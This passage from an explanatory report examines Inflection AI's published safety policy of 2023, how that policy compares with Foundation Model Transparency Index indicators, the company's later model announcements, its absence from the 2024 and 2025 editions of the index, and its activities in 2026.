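Later that month, Inflection published *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) for the AI Safety Summit, which the UK was about to host. According to *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the UK government had asked seven companies, including Inflection, to outline their safety policies in nine areas. The government then listed Inflection's policy alongside the others. The policy has nine headings and doesn't mention the index.

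Inflection wrote that its in-house safety team reviewed every model before launch, didn't answer to the product or technical teams, and could delay a launch or scrap a feature. It also hired outside experts for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its faults. Mental health professionals had helped check how its models handled sensitive conversations, and another group was investigating whether the models posed a biosecurity risk.

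Inflection wrote that its training data came mainly from "the same publicly available datasets" that other companies and academics used. Its lawyers and chief executive reviewed all of the data. Once a model was in use, the safety team watched for misuse around the clock, using "tripwire" systems that alerted on-call staff to suspicious patterns, such as systematic attempts to get past the safeguards. Inflection had also started a closed pilot of a bug bounty, which invited security researchers to report flaws in the models and the software around them. The company intended to open it more widely to the public by the end of the year.

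Two promises in the policy concern transparency. Inflection said its next milestone was a "more in-depth technical safety paper" to follow the June memo, in which it had promised to cover safety separately. It also said it was setting up a process to release "applicable safety documentation" with each new model.

This is far more than Inflection had written about safety in June. But it contains no test results, so readers had to take the company's word that its standards were strict and its models met them.

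### Would the policy have raised the score?

The policy came out too late to count toward the score, but the table compares it with eight of the indicators on which Inflection scored zero. The verdicts in the last column are estimates based on the published definitions.

| Indicator | What a developer had to disclose | What Inflection wrote in the policy | Would it have earned the point? |
|---|---|---|---|
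| Release decision-making | A clear protocol for deciding whether to release a model | A model that fails the safety team's tests cannot launch | Probably |
| Usage policy enforcement | Most of the enforcement process | Tripwires, investigation by on-call staff, blocking of malicious users | Possibly |
| Data source selection | How it chooses datasets, even if incomplete | Lawyers and the chief executive decide whether to use each one | Possibly |
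| Description of risks | Several risks, covering both ordinary use and malicious use | Discriminatory output, explicit content, biosecurity | Possibly |
| Data sources | Named websites, databases or suppliers | "Publicly available datasets" | No |
| Third-party evaluation of risks | Public results from independent testers | Outside experts, but no results | No |
| Evaluation of intentional harm | Measured results for several kinds of misuse | A biosecurity investigation, but no results | No |
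| Detection of machine-generated content | A way to detect the model's output | Talks with other companies about standards | No |

The case for the release point is strongest, because the definition accepts a company-wide protocol. When discussing release decisions, Bommasani and colleagues noted that Anthropic had published its own responsible scaling policy after the cutoff, which suggests that they considered such documents relevant.

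A point for data source selection would have been Inflection's first in the upstream domain. The case for it is weaker, because Inflection said who reviewed the data and which kinds of concern they weighed (legal, safety and ethical), but not what would lead them to reject a dataset. The point for describing risks is also debatable, because Inflection said it tested for these risks but didn't explain how they might arise in Inflection-1.

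If the scorers had awarded Inflection all four points, it would have had 25 and tied with AI21 Labs for eighth place. With only the release point, it would have had 22 and stayed ninth.

Most of the zeros on risk would have remained either way. Under the definition for third-party evaluation, a developer that reports outside testing but doesn't publish the results scores zero, which is almost exactly Inflection's situation. The scorers could accept a justification for withholding part of an evaluation, but Inflection didn't offer one for its red-teaming. No indicator in the 2023 index covered bug bounties. The 2025 edition added one, but it requires a public program, so the closed pilot wouldn't have qualified.

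### Did the promised safety documents appear?

Inflection announced its next model about three weeks later in *Inflection-2* (2023). In the announcement's one paragraph on safety, the company said its safety team rigorously evaluated its models, but it gave no safety results and didn't mention the promised paper. Strictly speaking, Inflection hadn't yet broken its promise about documentation, because that promise covered models it released. Inflection-2 had finished training but still had to be aligned before the company put it into Pi.

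The announcement was unusually open about computing power, however. Inflection wrote that it had trained the model on 5,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, using about 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the individual calculations that make up training). The chip count would have been precise enough for the hardware indicator, and the operation count might well have earned the point for total computation. That second indicator requires a figure precise to one significant digit and a clear statement of whether it covers one training run or the experiments too. Inflection's wording suggests a single run.

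Inflection also thanked NVIDIA, Microsoft and CoreWeave for helping to build the cluster that made it possible to train both Inflection-1 and Inflection-2. This supplied the link to Inflection-1 that its June post had lacked, and would have strengthened its case for the third-party partners point. Barely two months after the cutoff, Inflection was volunteering the kind of information it had lost points for omitting, perhaps because large numbers are good advertising.

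Inflection-2.5 is a better test of the promise, because Inflection put it into Pi on the day it announced the model, 7 March 2024. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (2024) praises the company's "extraordinary safety standards" but gives no safety results and refers to no safety documentation. Inflection may have published the technical paper or a separate safety document elsewhere, but if so, it missed two obvious chances to tell readers.

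Unlike the Inflection-1 memo, the announcement included results for the model that people were talking to in Pi, though Inflection warned that their experience could differ because of web search and other product features. Inflection released the physics exam questions it had used. It also published a corrected version of MT-Bench, a test for chatbots, after finding that nearly a quarter of the examples in reasoning, mathematics and coding had wrong answers or flawed premises.

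Inflection also reported that Pi had one million daily users and six million monthly users, which might have been enough for the 2023 index's point on the number of people affected. But it disclosed less about computation than it had before. It wrote that training Inflection-2.5 had taken 40% as much computation as GPT-4, and Inflection-1 about 4%. OpenAI hadn't published GPT-4's total, so readers could only guess the actual amounts.

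Later in 2024, Inflection finally launched a commercial API with two Inflection 3.0 models. According to Maginative's *Inflection AI Unveils Enterprise Offering with New Inflection 3.0 Models*, one was for Pi-style conversation and the other for following instructions precisely. Customers paid $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (a token is a short chunk of text). Under the 2023 definitions, an API like this should have earned the point for black-box access that Inflection-1 missed. It is unclear whether the models came with any safety documentation.

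Inflection made a further safety commitment after the October 2023 policy. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish protocols for managing severe risks from their most advanced models, and four more joined later. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists Inflection among the companies that agreed but have not yet published a protocol. Inflection is also not among the twelve companies with published policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

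METR evidently doesn't count the October 2023 document. One likely reason is that the policies METR studied set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company has to take extra precautions. Inflection had promised to check safety at each step as its models grew, but it never said what finding would make it stop.

### Why Inflection has no 2024 score

The second edition of the index, published in May 2024, doesn't include Inflection because the company declined to take part. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) records this in a footnote, which also names Cohere, but doesn't give either company's reasons.

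In 2023 the researchers collected the information themselves, so a company's refusal to take part would have made no difference. For the 2024 index they kept the same 100 indicators and standards but asked each company to submit a report addressing every indicator. They worried that their own searches had missed things, and that they had sometimes had to guess whether a stray sentence on a website answered a question. Searching also took a great deal of work. The new method also let companies disclose new information in their reports, which the team would then publish.

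The team contacted the leaders of 19 companies in December 2023 and January 2024, and 14 submitted reports. The five that didn't were Inflection, Cohere, 01.AI, Databricks and xAI, and the team didn't score them from public information.

On 19 March 2024, Inflection AI announced in *The new Inflection* (2024) that Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan were leaving to start a new division called Microsoft AI. Sean White became chief executive, and Reid Hoffman, the third co-founder, stayed on the board. The company would now focus on building custom models for businesses. Microsoft also licensed Inflection's models and hired much of its staff, according to Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025).

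No source connects the departures with Inflection's decision not to submit a report, and the dates don't fit very well. The other companies submitted their reports in February, weeks before the announcement. Inflection may have been distracted by then if talks with Microsoft had already begun.

### What the absence does to comparisons

AI21 Labs, Inflection's nearest rival in 2023, shows how much a company could gain by reporting. Its score rose from 25 in 2023 to 75 in 2024. Both scores were for Jurassic-2, so the increase didn't come from a newer model. AI21 Labs had no upstream points in 2023, but in 2024 it earned all four for methods and six of the seven for compute. It published its first model card (a standard summary of a model's properties) for Jurassic-2 and estimated the carbon emissions from building the model at 200 to 300 tons.

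*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of AI21's 2024 points came from information the company had never published before. About 37 points were therefore for information that was already public, compared with 25 the previous autumn. Either AI21 had published more in the meantime, or its report pointed the scorers to material they had overlooked or judged too vague.

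The eight companies in both editions gained 19 points on average, but OpenAI gained only one, so Inflection would not necessarily have seen a similar rise. It could easily have earned some points, such as for the chip count of Inflection-2, but we don't know whether it would have disclosed its data sources or what it paid its data workers.

Inflection's 21 is also not directly comparable with the 2024 scores. It reflects what researchers could find by searching in September 2023, whereas the 2024 scores reflect what companies were willing to report when asked directly. Adding the 21 to the 2024 ranking, where the lowest score was 33, would misleadingly put Inflection last by a wide margin.

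The missing companies also affect the averages. The mean rose 21 points, from 37 to 58. Without Cohere and Inflection, the 2023 mean would have been 39.4, so their departure accounts for a little over two of those points. Companies that decline to report may well have less to show, in which case the 2024 average makes the industry look more transparent than it was.

### The 2025 edition, and Inflection in 2026

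Inflection is also missing from the December 2025 edition, and the reason is less clear this time. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13, including six that had not submitted reports, so a company could no longer stay out of the ranking just by declining. They count ten companies that they contacted but that didn't participate. They name only nine of these, and Inflection isn't among them, so it's unclear from the paper whether they contacted it.

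They also left out developers that had not released a foundation model in 2025. That rule could explain Inflection's absence, though they don't link it to the company. A 2025 score would have been hard to compare with the old one anyway, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine had stayed the same.

Inflection is still in business in 2026 and still runs Pi. After its turn toward business customers, its publicity now emphasizes consumers again. In July, it launched a research and experiments arm called Inflection AI Labs, along with Pi Journeys, a version of the assistant for people going through changes such as becoming a parent or switching careers (Inflection AI, 2026). Pi also gained reminders, to-do lists and shopping tools.

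The company wrote that all of this runs on "custom fine-tuned models" but didn't name them or say who had trained the underlying models. This matters for any future score, because a company that adapts someone else's model may not know the answers to many of the upstream questions. Inflection promised that the new arm would publish research and technical papers. The first is a report on how consumers use AI and what they want from it, not the technical safety paper Inflection promised in 2023.

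Inflection's current safety publications mostly concern how it runs Pi. Its *Transparency & Content Moderation Policy*, last updated in December 2025, lists eleven areas in which Pi follows specific safety protocols, including child safety, elections and mental health. Inflection commits to updating the page every six months. The policy gives no figures for how well the protocols work or how many accounts the company suspends.
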